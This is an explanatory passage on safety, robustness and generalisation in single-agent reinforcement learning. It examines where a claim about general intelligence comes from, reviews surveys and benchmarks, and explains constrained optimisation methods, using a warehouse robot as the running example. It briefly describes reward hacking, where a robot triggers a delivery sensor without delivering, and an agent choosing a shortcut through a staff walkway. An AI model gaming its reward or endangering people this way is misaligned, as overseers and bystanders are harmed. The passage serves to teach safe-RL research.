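# Safety, robustness and generalisation in single-agent reinforcement learning, and whether their limits stand in the way of general intelligence

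## What is claimed about reinforcement learning, and who claimed it?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A designer decides what earns reward. Researchers have used RL to build programs that outscore people at many Atari video games, beat the strongest human players at Go and control four-legged robots. Companies now use it to train the language models behind chatbots.

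Researchers who survey the field also report three persistent weaknesses in RL agents: they break safety limits, fail under small disturbances, and do poorly in situations they did not meet in training. Many authors conclude that these weaknesses hold back real-world use. A few go further and suggest that they stand in the way of general intelligence, roughly the ability to learn and perform well across a very wide range of tasks. That last suggestion has a short and rather odd history, which requires some vocabulary to follow.

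### The agent and its environment

Suppose a robot carries parcels around a warehouse. At each time step, it observes its situation and chooses an action, such as driving forward. The environment, meaning everything outside the robot's decision-making program, then moves to a new situation and returns a number called the reward. The loop then repeats from the new situation.

In *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) contrast RL with supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that experts provide. With RL, nobody has to show the robot a good route. They write that RL suits tasks where the goal is obvious but the way to reach it is not. In chess, for example, it is clear what counts as winning but much less clear how to win.

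The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has six parts, which researchers write as a tuple (S, A, P, R, ρ₀, γ):

- S is the set of states. For the robot, a state might combine its position, its load, its battery charge and the positions of any obstacles.
- A is the set of actions: drive forward, turn, pick up, put down.
- P gives the transition probabilities. P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. On a dry floor, "forward" might move the robot one metre 98 times in 100 and spin its wheels the other two.
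- R is the reward function, say +10 for delivering a parcel and −1 for each step spent driving.
- ρ₀ gives the probabilities of the possible starting states.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward the later it comes.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This is an idealisation for a real robot, because its camera captures an image, not the full state, and two quite different states can produce the same image.

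A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions: π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. To score a policy, one adds up the discounted rewards over an episode, which gives the return, and then averages over everything that chance could do:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is the expected value. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the robot drives for two steps and delivers its parcel on the third. The rewards are −1, −1 and +10, so the return is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. Now suppose that in one episode out of ten the robot fumbles the parcel on the third step, gets a reward of 0 and has to stop. Those episodes return −1.9. The policy's score is therefore 0.9 × 6.2 + 0.1 × (−1.9) = 5.39, and training adjusts the policy to raise this single number. If a shortcut allows delivery on the second step, with the same rate of fumbling, the score for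 taking it is 7.1. An agent that finds the shortcut will learn to use it, regardless of what else is on that route.

At the start the robot knows neither P nor R, and if it always repeats its best action so far, it may drive down the long aisle for ever. So the agent must sometimes take actions that look worse than the best one it knows, to learn what they lead to. This is called exploration. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez describe exploration and safety as conflicting. For example, a robot may learn that it should avoid shelves only after it has hit one.

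Q-learning, one of the classic algorithms, shows how experience becomes a policy. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each pair of state and action, and the entry estimates the return from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step the agent corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. If the entry for "forward" is 4, the step brings a reward of −1, and the best entry for the next state is 7, then the new estimate is −1 + 0.9 × 7 = 5.3. With α at 0.1, the entry moves a tenth of the way to that estimate, from 4 to 4.13. Over many such corrections, the value of a delivery spreads backwards along the route to it. The agent's policy is then to take the action with the highest entry.

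A table stops being practical once the robot steers by camera, because even a small camera can produce more distinct images than any table could hold. Deep RL replaces the table with a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The network can take in an image and output an estimate for each action, which is how the deep Q-network of Mnih and colleagues learned Atari games from the screen. It can also output action probabilities directly, in which case "policy-gradient" methods adjust the weights so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. Either way, the network produces an output for every possible image, including images unlike any in its training, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the output makes sense for those images. The framework also extends to language models that reason, which Bista's textbook *Reinforcement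 Learning* (2026) describes using largely the same symbols for states, actions, rewards and policies as it uses for tables like the one above.

During training, a policy's weights change. During deployment, the policy does its job, usually with its weights frozen. The warehouse robot would probably train in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, and then work on a real floor. In their 2022 survey, *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, Xu, Liu and colleagues look for weaknesses in each stage and in the transition between them. The claim about general intelligence traces back to this survey. With a self-driving car, for instance, an attacker might corrupt the rewards during training, or tamper with the steering of a good policy once it is on the road.

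### Safety, robustness and generalisation

In RL, safety means keeping specified unwanted outcomes, such as collisions, within a limit during deployment and sometimes during training. The warehouse robot is safe if it stays within its collision limit even when taking the shortcut across a staff walkway would earn more reward.

Robustness means maintaining performance despite disturbances, within a stated range, to the agent's observations, its actions, the environment's dynamics or the rewards. The robot is robust if it still delivers its parcels with a smear on its camera lens, or on a floor somewhat more slippery than the simulator's.

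Generalisation means performing well in environments that were not used for training. A robot trained in one warehouse generalises if it can work in another with an unfamiliar layout.

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez found that the term "safe RL" is used for four different things: performing consistently under varied conditions, staying within set constraints, pursuing an objective that matches what people really want, and allowing a human to step in. Consistent performance is close to what other authors call robustness. They regard an emergency stop, which lets a human step in, as mandatory for any real-world system, but doubt that it makes an agent safe by itself. Their own definition covers all four meanings. Most recent work on safe RL, including the survey by Xu and colleagues, is about constraints.

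The meaning of "robust" has changed less. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez trace "robust RL" to Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya, who used it for learning that allows for disturbed inputs and errors in the model of the environment. Later surveys concentrate on uncertain transition probabilities, that is, on uncertainty about how the environment will respond to an action, rather than on disturbed inputs. A sentence such as "RL agents are not yet safe or robust" can therefore mean several things, some much easier to show than others.

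### One learner with a fixed goal

The term "single-agent" also limits the claim. It means that there is one learner and that everything else, including other robots and people, is part of the environment. If a member of staff steps into the aisle, this counts as a chance event in P, just like a wheel slipping.

Multi-agent RL drops that simplification. Zhou, Liu and Tang (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, model the problem as a stochastic game, in which each agent has its own actions and reward function, and the next state depends on all the agents' actions. For any one robot in a learning fleet, the environment is then no longer Markovian, because the other robots' policies keep changing. The same action in the same place can lead to different results from one week to the next. This makes teamwork unreliable, in addition to any problems each robot has alone.

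Xu and colleagues apply the other word, "intrinsic", to their survey because they assume that human preferences, the agent and the environment have all been settled beforehand. An intrinsic vulnerability is one that remains under that assumption. If the warehouse's managers have written down exactly the right rewards and collision limit, and the trained robot still runs into people, the fault is intrinsic.

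Xu and colleagues discuss "extrinsic" concerns at the end of their survey. These involve the people around the machine: whether anyone can explain its decisions, whether it protects private information, whether it acts ethically and fairly, and whether people trust it. The robot's camera films the staff all day, which raises a privacy concern however well the robot drives. Such concerns have grown as RL has moved into language models. The dissertation *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) names the appropriate disclosure of information as a norm that RL-trained policies must now respect.

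The restriction to intrinsic faults leaves out one of the best-known worries about RL, that designers will reward the wrong thing, which Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez do count under safety. But it also rules out blaming the gaps on badly chosen goals. If the gaps persist when the goal is right, better goal-setting alone will not close them.

### Where the claim comes from

In the introduction to the 2023 survey, Zhou and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues for the view that the "intrinsic safety, robustness, and generalization of RL still need to improve". The sentence continues with the claim about general intelligence, "making it challenging to realize accurate general intelligence".

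The first half is a fair report of the earlier survey, but nothing in the survey corresponds to the second half. Xu and colleagues never mention general intelligence. They are concerned with deployment. They begin with uses of RL in transport, manufacturing, security and health care, and say that researchers must prove such systems trustworthy before consumers will embrace them. Their closing list of ten takeaways asks for things like better simulators, standard benchmarks and ways to certify behaviour in rare but catastrophic situations. The slip may have come from the phrases "digital trustworthy intelligence" and "physical trustworthy intelligence" in that list, but those passages are about whether machines are reliable, not how wide a range of tasks they can learn.

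So Zhou and colleagues added the whole step from the three gaps to general intelligence. They gave no argument for it, did not define general intelligence, and did not explain what would make it "accurate". A charitable reader could take the citation to cover only the first half of the sentence and the rest to be their own comment. On that reading they did not misreport the source, but their claim is still unsupported. The claim is also modest, since "challenging" is much weaker than "impossible".

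Zhou and colleagues also did not build on the claim. Their next sentences are about the reliability of teams of agents. Later in the survey, they say that problems with safety, robustness and generalisation limit the use of multi-agent RL in the real world, which is the deployment argument again. Their conclusion covers practical applications and does not return to general intelligence. The claim was a passing remark, but the citation makes it look like the finding of a survey with more than two hundred references.

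*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which presents a set of tests for RL agents, explicitly links generalisation to general intelligence. It says that some researchers would count any agent that can learn a broad range of tasks, and match or beat people at them, as an artificial general intelligence. It also notes that one agent had mastered Go purely by playing against itself, but that it was unclear whether the same learning algorithm would do well at driving a car or managing a power plant.

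This is close to the later claim, but the 2019 doubt concerns a learning algorithm that starts afresh on each new task. Generalisation, as Xu and colleagues use the word, concerns what an agent carries over from its training environments to others, with little or no further practice there. An algorithm that could produce an excellent robot for every warehouse, but only by retraining at length in each one, would answer the 2019 doubt without generalising in this sense. The 2019 passage also poses an open question, which does not involve safety or robustness.

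Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021), writing on what deep RL might mean for society, called it one of the most promising routes to more autonomous AI systems that can flexibly solve a range of problems. They also named new safety risks among its possible consequences. On this view, the danger comes from RL becoming general, which is nearly the reverse of the claim that safety problems keep it from becoming general.

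Since 2023, researchers have continued to point to gaps in safety, robustness and generalisation, mostly without claiming that these stand in the way of general intelligence. Chen's thesis, *Overcoming the challenges of reinforcement learning* (2025), names safety, generalisation and sample efficiency (how much trial and error an agent needs) as the most important obstacles to putting RL into practice. The list omits robustness, which suggests that safety, robustness and generalisation are just one convenient grouping of RL's problems among several. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) states that even extensive training cannot ensure that agents will respect constraints in new states. It is concerned with robots and other machines whose unsafe actions would do real damage.

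What travels under one sentence is really three claims:

1. The gaps exist: agents trained by RL do break safety limits, fail under small disturbances and do poorly in unfamiliar environments.
2. The gaps obstruct deployment.
3. The gaps obstruct general intelligence.

These claims need different evidence. Experiments can show that a gap exists for a given agent in a given environment. Whether the gap obstructs deployment also depends on what engineers can do around the agent. A robot that sometimes exceeds its collision limit may still be usable in an aisle that people cannot enter, or with a separate program that overrides dangerous actions. The claim about general intelligence needs an account of what general intelligence requires and a reason why an agent with these gaps could not meet those requirements, which no experiment on a warehouse robot can supply by itself. A machine might be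 too unreliable to use around warehouse staff and still be able to learn an enormous range of tasks. Xu and colleagues offer evidence that the gaps exist and reasons to think that they matter for deployment, but their survey does not support the 2023 sentence's claim about general intelligence.

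## What do the surveys of the field establish?

Xu and colleagues read and sorted other researchers' papers, many of which propose ways to make agents safer, more robust or more adaptable. They ran no experiments of their own. Their survey has a chapter each on robustness, safety and generalisation. Each chapter defines its terms, explains how agents go wrong, groups the remedies and lists the benchmarks, the standard tasks on which researchers test agents.

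The survey sorts faults by the part of the MDP where they enter. A fault can enter through what the warehouse robot observes (a smeared lens), the actions it carries out (a worn motor), the dynamics of its surroundings (a wet floor) or the rewards (a counter that misses deliveries). The survey also separates training from deployment, a division that applies to all four.

For generalisation, the survey arranges the papers in a grid. The rows show which part of the MDP differs between environments, and the columns show whether the test environments come from the same distribution as the training environments, a different one, or one that keeps changing. The row for changed dynamics has more entries than the other three rows together. Xu and colleagues suggest that this imbalance comes from robotics, where engineers want policies that still work outside the simulator. In the column for changing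 distributions, one paper is the only entry in three of the four rows. The nearly empty cells therefore reflect a lack of research and are no reason to think that agents cope well in those cases.

The survey ends with ten takeaways, all of which call for further work:

- Someone who trains an agent for robustness must choose which disturbances to prepare it for, and there is no settled principle for choosing.
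- Training against an adversary, a program that disturbs the agent on purpose, can make policies overcautious and training unstable.
- Machine learning, control engineering and robotics define safe RL differently, and researchers need to work out which definition suits which use.
- Complex systems are hard to keep safe, especially when the risks are hard to predict. Safety during training, or in an environment that changes over time, is "wide open".
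- Few test environments exist for measuring trustworthiness.
- Research on generalisation is younger than research on the other two properties and lacks a common theory and standard tests.
- The move from simulator to reality needs more realistic simulators, algorithms that adapt on the spot, and ways to certify behaviour in rare catastrophes.
- Researchers know little about how the three properties affect each other and the agent's performance at its task.
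- Engineers should design a robot's body and its learning algorithm together.
- Designers must consider the people around the machine, including their privacy and their trust.

Xu and colleagues make three complaints about benchmarks. The most important, in their view, is that the test tasks are too simple and too unlike the real world for the results to carry over to it. The second is that the creators of a benchmark usually fix its tasks and settings by hand, so the tests lack variety and reflect their creators' biases. The third is that benchmarks usually draw their test situations at random, and random draws seldom produce a catastrophe.

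Suppose a robot has a grave accident in one episode out of 100,000. A test of 1,000 random episodes has a 99% chance of containing no accident and so giving the robot a perfect safety score. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one accident, the tester needs about 300,000 episodes. To avoid this problem, some newer benchmarks generate dangerous situations on purpose, but the tester then needs a model of how often such situations arise, and that model may be wrong.

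### Surveys of one property at a time

Older and narrower surveys show how much depends on definitions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines safe RL as learning to maximise expected return where it is important "to ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints" during "learning and/or deployment". The two uses of "and/or" allow nine combinations, one of which covers an agent that breaks every constraint in training but performs reasonably once deployed. The survey divides methods into those that change what the agent is trying to maximise and those that use outside knowledge or a measure of risk to change how it explores.

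*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists five definitions of safety, two from general reference works and three from research. Under one of the research definitions, a safe agent never enters states that people have labelled unsafe. Under another, it acts, reasons and generalises as people want. Under the third, it can always return to any state it has visited, so its mistakes are reversible.

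The same robot can be safe under one of these definitions and unsafe under another. If the warehouse robot rolls down a loading ramp that is too steep for it to climb, it fails the test of reversibility, but it passes the first of these three tests if nobody has labelled the bottom of the ramp unsafe. Under Xu and colleagues' approach, the robot is safe as long as its expected total cost stays within the limit, and being stuck adds to that total only if a designer has assigned it a cost.

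The surveys also divide the properties differently. Gu and colleagues count resistance to an attacker as part of safety, whereas Xu and colleagues put it under robustness. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez extend robustness to cover uncertainty in all the information the agent receives, and include all of this in their definition of safe RL. The outline of *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Moos, Hansel and colleagues, 2022) groups methods by what they guard against: uncertain transitions and rewards, outside disturbances, altered actions or faulty observations. This is close to the scheme in the broader survey. Moos, Hansel and colleagues conclude that current algorithms struggle with uncertainty, disturbances and structural changes in the environment.

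Xu and colleagues use the same mathematical framework as Kirk and colleagues' 2023 survey, but their definition of generalisation is looser. Kirk and colleagues survey zero-shot generalisation, where the agent must perform in a new environment without any further learning. Xu and colleagues also allow some practice there. A robot that needs an hour in a new warehouse before it works well would count as generalising only under Xu and colleagues' definition.

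Despite these disagreements, the surveys all model the agent's task as an MDP, treat a high average return as insufficient, and aim for agents that people can use outside the laboratory. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the surveys were independent, but Xu and colleagues cite the surveys by García and Fernández, Gu, Moos and Kirk, and all of them draw on overlapping sets of papers. The 2022 survey also lists some work under two headings, so adding up the papers under each heading would count some of them twice. For example, it lists one well-known method, which trains an agent while an adversary applies disturbing forces to it, as a remedy for both poor robustness and poor generalisation.

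### What reviews from 2025 and 2026 add

The most useful of the recent reviews tackles the confusion of terms directly. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a single step of interaction and split its probability into factors:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

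Here o is what the agent observes, and the other symbols are as before. Each factor can change. The robot may start work in a different place, which changes the first factor; this factor counts as a separate source of change only at the start of an episode. Someone may tilt the robot's camera. Its network may run on a cheaper chip that rounds the numbers, so that the same policy picks different actions. The floor may become slippery, or the managers may change what earns reward. On this account, a distribution shift is a change in at least one of the mechanisms behind these factors. Moving obstacles therefore count as a shift only if the rule that moves them changes, even though every step looks different under a fixed rule.

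The taxonomy then classifies the shift by when the change happens: between training and testing, while the agent is still learning, or both. The two classifications together specify the shift. Wibowo and colleagues want every claim of robustness to state both, because success against one shift is weak evidence of success against others. They support this partly by reanalysing published benchmarks. On tasks with a simulated robot hand, one image-based method lost about 30% of its success rate under drastic colour changes and 81% under a drastic change of camera view. A rival method lost 64% and 43% respectively. Which method is more robust therefore depends on what the tester changed. The percentages are approximate, since Wibowo and colleagues read the starting values off published graphs, but the reversal is large enough that this hardly affects the conclusion.

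They also ran their own experiments in a simple 30-by-30 grid, changing one factor after 250 episodes while the agent kept learning. When the obstacles began to move, a deep Q-network recovered almost fully. This change harmed proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, more than any other change did. With only five runs per condition, several of the smaller differences could be noise.

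Even this taxonomy adds to the disagreement over terms. Xu and colleagues call repainting the objects in a scene a change in observation, while Wibowo and colleagues call it a change in the starting state, because the scene differs but the camera does not. Partly because of this definition, Wibowo and colleagues found no test of a changed observation mechanism in the studies they mapped. They chose those studies as illustrations, so the finding does not describe the literature as a whole.

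Two other reviews cover more ground in less depth. In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) review work from 2021 to 2025 on attacks and defences, and classify attacks by whether they corrupt the agent's states, actions, rewards or model. They list generalisation, computing demands and scalability among the problems that still need work. In *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) used software to process more than 2,000 papers on RL environments. They describe a field that has split between language models and agents for specific domains, and complain that researchers often pick test environments for their popularity, whether or not they suit the question.

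The 2022 takeaway about missing test environments is now partly out of date. Robust-Gymnasium, a benchmark from 2025, can disturb observations, actions, rewards and the environment itself within one suite. But Wibowo and colleagues found no existing study that changed each of their five factors in the same environment while an agent kept learning, so they built their own.

The conclusion about conflicting definitions plainly holds. The conclusion about choosing which disturbances to prepare for also holds, because requiring researchers to report their choice does not tell them what to choose. The needs that Wu and colleagues list suggest that training against adversaries is still resource-intensive and limited. The new taxonomy supplies a vocabulary for a common theory of generalisation, but it is too recent to have become standard.

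Research on safety in changing environments has made only a little progress. In one 2025 study that Wibowo and colleagues mapped, between 2 and 10 of the 15 unsafe cells in a grid move after the agent has trained. The agent updates its estimate of the danger when it enters a hazard. This is progress in adaptation, but a robot that must run into a new hazard to learn about it is not yet safe in the everyday sense.

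The calls for better simulators, for designing body and algorithm together, and for attention to people have no clear end point, so it means little that they still apply. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy AI*, a one-page overview for the AAAI conference, Wei (2026) calls safety guarantees indispensable in areas such as driving and health care. This shows that such guarantees are still a goal, but not how close anyone has come to achieving them.

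### What a review can show

A review can establish that a particular agent failed a particular test and that many researchers thought the failure worth working on, but not how often agents fail in use. That would require counts of the failures, the agents in use and the hours they ran, which papers seldom report. Gu and colleagues remark that most applications of RL so far are simulations that do not consider safety.

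Publication incentives also bias the literature. Researchers who propose a defence need a failure to defend against, so many papers describe agents that break. Companies have little reason to write papers about robots that have worked well for a year, and even less to write about robots that keep failing. Leaving out these successes and failures biases the record in opposite directions, and nobody can tell from the reviews alone which bias is larger.

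Reviews also repeat one another. Luo and colleagues write that agents with superhuman scores "fail catastrophically" under minor changes, but they are summarising earlier work in their introduction and did not measure this in their analysis of 2,000 papers. Wu and colleagues say they know of no comprehensive review of attacks on deep RL, although Xu and colleagues had already pointed readers to several reviews of attacks and defences. Specialists also find gaps in the broad surveys. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that one otherwise detailed survey covers only a few Lyapunov and barrier function methods, which use mathematical functions from control theory to keep a system stable or out of danger.

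### Can benchmark results say anything about unseen problems?

The RL researcher Eugene Vinitsky makes a more basic criticism, which applies to the papers that the surveys collect. In *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms* (2026), he asks why people still use variants of PPO a decade after its invention. He answers that better algorithms may well exist, but the field has no agreed way to recognise them.

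He argues that nobody cares about Atari scores for their own sake. A paper that reports an improvement on Atari implies that the improvement will carry over to some other problem, which the paper never names. This was easier to believe in computer vision, because the standard set of photographs was interesting in itself and resembled many other tasks. RL has no such benchmark, so readers take the idea from a paper, ignore the numbers and go back to PPO, which has already worked in games, robotics and language models. A new technique gets adopted only if it is part of a spectacular success, and even then it might make results worse on other problems.

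Vinitsky's argument is about algorithms that train afresh on each problem, as was the 2019 question of whether an algorithm that mastered Go could also learn to drive. It therefore does not show that trained agents generalise badly, but it does cast doubt on any survey's conclusions about which remedies work.

If PPO's record in games and robotics gave people good reason to try it on language models, then results on some problems are some evidence about others. Vinitsky accepts that the record is evidence but complains that it takes a decade to build. The record is also less impressive than it looks, because an algorithm that everybody tries first will collect more successes than an equally good one that nobody tries.

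Vinitsky's preferred remedy is to test algorithms on a very large number of benchmarks and keep the changes that help overall. This would take a lot of computation. He notes that even 50 training runs, each with different random numbers, can be too few to establish a difference between two algorithms. Faster simulators reduce the computing time, but they favour some kinds of algorithm over others, and the benchmarks would still be stand-ins for the problems people care about. Ranking algorithms on half of the benchmarks and checking whether the ranking holds on the other half could at least test his pessimism, but he reports no such measurement. The reversals that Wibowo and colleagues found suggest that a single overall ranking would often fail on new benchmarks, but that it may be possible to establish narrower claims, such as "this method tolerates new colours".

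The argument is also weaker for people who know exactly what they want an agent to do. A warehouse owner, for example, can test the robot in her warehouse and does not need to know how its algorithm would perform on all possible problems.

For the three gaps, Vinitsky's argument implies that bad benchmark scores, like good ones, do not automatically carry over to unseen problems. One failure on a benchmark proves that a trained agent *can* fail, with no assumption about other problems. But the claim that agents will fail at untested tasks, or that RL cannot lead to general intelligence, extrapolates from benchmarks to unseen problems.

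## Why does maximising reward not make an agent safe?

Training raises a single number, and anything that number leaves out has no influence on what the agent learns. The warehouse robot scored 7.1 with the shortcut and 5.39 without it, and neither score takes into account the people on the staff walkway. The robot is rewarded for fast deliveries, which the managers do want, but they also want it to keep away from people, and the reward doesn't include that. This is a separate problem from reward hacking, which would occur if the robot learned to trigger the delivery sensor without delivering anything.

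It is usually easier to limit the robot's close approaches to people, and let it maximise reward within that limit, than to subtract a penalty for each one. To set a penalty, the managers must decide how many deliveries a close approach is worth, and a penalty that works in a quiet warehouse may be far too small in a busy one.

### Limits on cost

A constrained MDP adds a cost function c to the ordinary MDP, along with a limit κ on the expected total cost. The task is then:

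maximise V_r(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ] subject to V_c(π) = E[ Σₜ cₜ ] ≤ κ

V_r is the expected return, as before, and V_c is the expected cost of an episode. Some papers discount the cost as well. A designer can use several costs, each with its own limit.

Suppose an episode is one shift, and the cost is the number of seconds the robot spends within a metre of a person, with a limit of 25. Policy A uses the walkway, earns a reward of 10 and has a cost of 40. Policy B goes the long way round, earns 6 and has a cost of 10. Only B is within the limit. If the robot tosses a coin before each shift to choose between A and B, its expected reward is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, and its expected cost is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25. This meets the limit exactly, and no other mixture of the two earns more without exceeding it, but the robot still spends 40 seconds too close to people on half of all shifts.

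Whether this matters depends on what the cost represents. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that limits on expected cost suit things like battery use and wear, where a good day can make up for a bad one, but not collisions with people. Gu and colleagues list one alternative, which limits the probability of a bad episode by requiring P(Σₜ cₜ ≤ b) ≥ η. If the robot must stay within 25 seconds on at least 90% of shifts, it can choose A on only one shift in ten, and its expected reward falls to 6.4. If it must stay within 25 seconds on every shift, it can choose only B.

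All of these limits apply to whole episodes. A state-wise limit instead requires cₜ ≤ κ at every step. This can stop the robot from using up its whole allowance in one step, which an episode limit permits, but it still lets small costs add up.

The designer must also decide when the limit applies. "Safe deployment" requires only the final policy to respect the limit, while "safe exploration" requires every policy the agent tries while learning to respect it. Xu and colleagues note that researchers have written less about safe exploration and state-wise limits because both are harder to achieve.

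Xu and colleagues call a policy "tempting" if it earns more than the best safe policy. A is tempting because it earns 10 and the best safe policy earns 8, and so is any mixture that chooses A on more than half of shifts. A tempting policy always breaks the limit, because no safe policy can earn more than the best one. If a task has no tempting policies, the limit makes no difference and ordinary RL will find a safe optimum. If it has some, an agent that keeps getting better at the task will eventually become unsafe.

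### Putting a price on violations

The most common approach turns the limit into a price. The Lagrangian, a standard tool from optimisation, combines reward and cost:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) + λ(κ − V_c(π))

The multiplier λ is zero or more, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned price of violating the constraint. Training alternates between two updates:

1. Hold λ fixed and adjust the policy to raise L. Since λκ is then a constant, this is ordinary RL with a reward of r − λc, apart from any difference in discounting.
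2. Run the policy, measure its cost, and set λ ← max(0, λ + η(V_c − κ)), where η is now a step size. The price rises when the policy is over the limit and falls when it is under.

For policy A, L is 10 + λ(25 − 40) = 10 − 15λ. For policy B, it is 6 + λ(25 − 10) = 6 + 15λ. The two are equal when 30λ = 4, so the multiplier λ is 4/30, or about 0.133, and both policies then score 8. This multiplier is also the extra reward per second gained by slightly loosening the limit. Raising the limit from 25 to 28 seconds would let the robot choose A on 60% of shifts and earn an average of 8.4, a gain of 0.4 for three extra seconds, or 4/30 per second.

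A scores higher when λ is below 4/30, and B scores higher when λ is above it. Suppose λ starts at 0.10 and η is 0.004. The robot learns A, which is 15 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.06 to 0.16. Now B scores higher, so the robot learns B. B is 15 under the limit, so λ falls back to 0.10 and the cycle repeats. Even when λ is exactly 4/30, A, B and every mixture of them score 8, so the correct λ does not single out the mixture that meets the limit. For the same reason, no fixed penalty could single it out.

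Real training is less abrupt, because a neural network changes only a little with each update, but delays produce a similar swing. The penalty for violations rises while the policy exceeds the safety limit, and the policy takes time to respond. By the time the policy is back within the limit, the penalty is too high and the robot becomes overcautious. To dampen the swings, Stooke and colleagues used a PID controller from engineering. The plain update only accumulates past violations, whereas theirs also responds to the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and treats both earlier updates as special cases.

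Computing the best λ for the current policy, instead of adjusting λ in small steps, does not help. With A fixed, L is 10 − 15λ, which is lowest when λ is as large as possible. With B fixed, L is lowest when λ is zero. The best λ therefore jumps between the two ends of its permitted range. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "bang-bang" response and proposes an update that avoids the jumps. The update met the limit on mean cost in all six of the paper's test settings.

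State-wise limits make the problem worse, because each state needs its own penalty weight and a second network has to supply it. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such a network can penalise safe states just because they are near dangerous ones.

The Lagrangian method needs no model of the environment, only a cost signal and a limit. Xu and colleagues report that, under mild assumptions, the alternating updates can converge to a solution of the original problem, but individual policies along the way may be unsafe. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) distinguishes two ways to add up violations. "Weak" regret lets an overcautious episode cancel out an unsafe one, so a robot that alternates between A and B has a total violation of zero. "Strong" regret counts only the excesses, so the same robot's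 total grows by 15 every other shift. The paper's algorithm keeps the strong total growing more slowly than the number of episodes. The share of episodes whose policy exceeds the limit by any given amount therefore shrinks towards zero, but no particular episode is certain to be safe.

The method also works poorly when the cost limit is zero. Wagner and colleagues point out that the penalty weight can then never fall, because no policy has a cost below zero. If the weight starts too low, the agent behaves unsafely for a long time, and if it ever gets too high, the agent stays overly cautious.

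### Taking small steps within the limit

Constrained policy optimisation, or CPO, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, checks the limit before each update. It considers only policies close to the current one, a neighbourhood called the trust region, and picks the one with the highest predicted reward among those that it predicts will meet the limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write the predicted limit for methods of this kind roughly as:

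V_c(πₖ) + (1/(1 − γ)) E[ A_c(s, a) ] ≤ κ

Here πₖ is the current policy, and costs are discounted. A_c(s, a) is the extra cost of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, compared with following the current policy throughout. The agent estimates the expected value for a new policy from past episodes. Those episodes contain only states that the current policy visits, so the steps have to be small because the estimate becomes unreliable for a policy that would visit other states.

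If the predictions were exact, a robot that started within the limit would stay within it throughout training, without needing a model of the warehouse. In practice, CPO simplifies the mathematics and works from a finite sample of episodes. Xu and colleagues warn that the resulting errors can cause it to satisfy its constraints poorly.

When no nearby policy meets the limit, CPO switches to a recovery step, which ignores reward and reduces the violation as fast as possible. Wagner and colleagues prove that this can keep the agent from ever reaching the best safe policy. Suppose a robot can reach a parcel only through a side corridor, where it hits a shelf if it drives fast but is safe if it drives slowly, and the limit on collisions is zero. The best policy is to enter the corridor and drive slowly. But at first the robot sometimes drives fast there, so entering more often would raise the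 expected number of collisions, and no update makes it more likely to enter. If it starts out entering half the time, it can never get more than half the reward of the best safe policy.

Their own method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to cut cost by only part of the most it could, 75% in their main experiments. The robot can use the rest of the step to earn more reward, or to learn to drive slowly. They prove that, for small problems and exact updates, this leads to the lowest possible cost and then to the highest reward available at that cost.

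### Correcting actions before they happen

Other methods check each action before the robot carries it out, without changing the policy. The simplest is a safety layer, which replaces a proposed action with the nearest one that a model predicts will keep the next step within the limit. If the model is right, this protects the robot for one step, but a robot already moving at full speed two metres from a wall may have no safe action left.

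A shield accounts for consequences further ahead. Engineers use a model to work out in advance the states from which the robot can still avoid a collision, and the shield blocks any action that might take the robot outside that set. If the model is correct, the shield prevents all collisions, even while the policy is untrained and choosing actions at random. Wagner and colleagues note that shields typically need accurate models and can require a lot of computation.

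Control barrier functions come from control engineering. The designer chooses a function h that is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. If the robot must stay at least one metre from people, h can be its distance from the nearest person minus one. Every action must then satisfy:

h(sₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − α) h(sₜ), with α between 0 and 1

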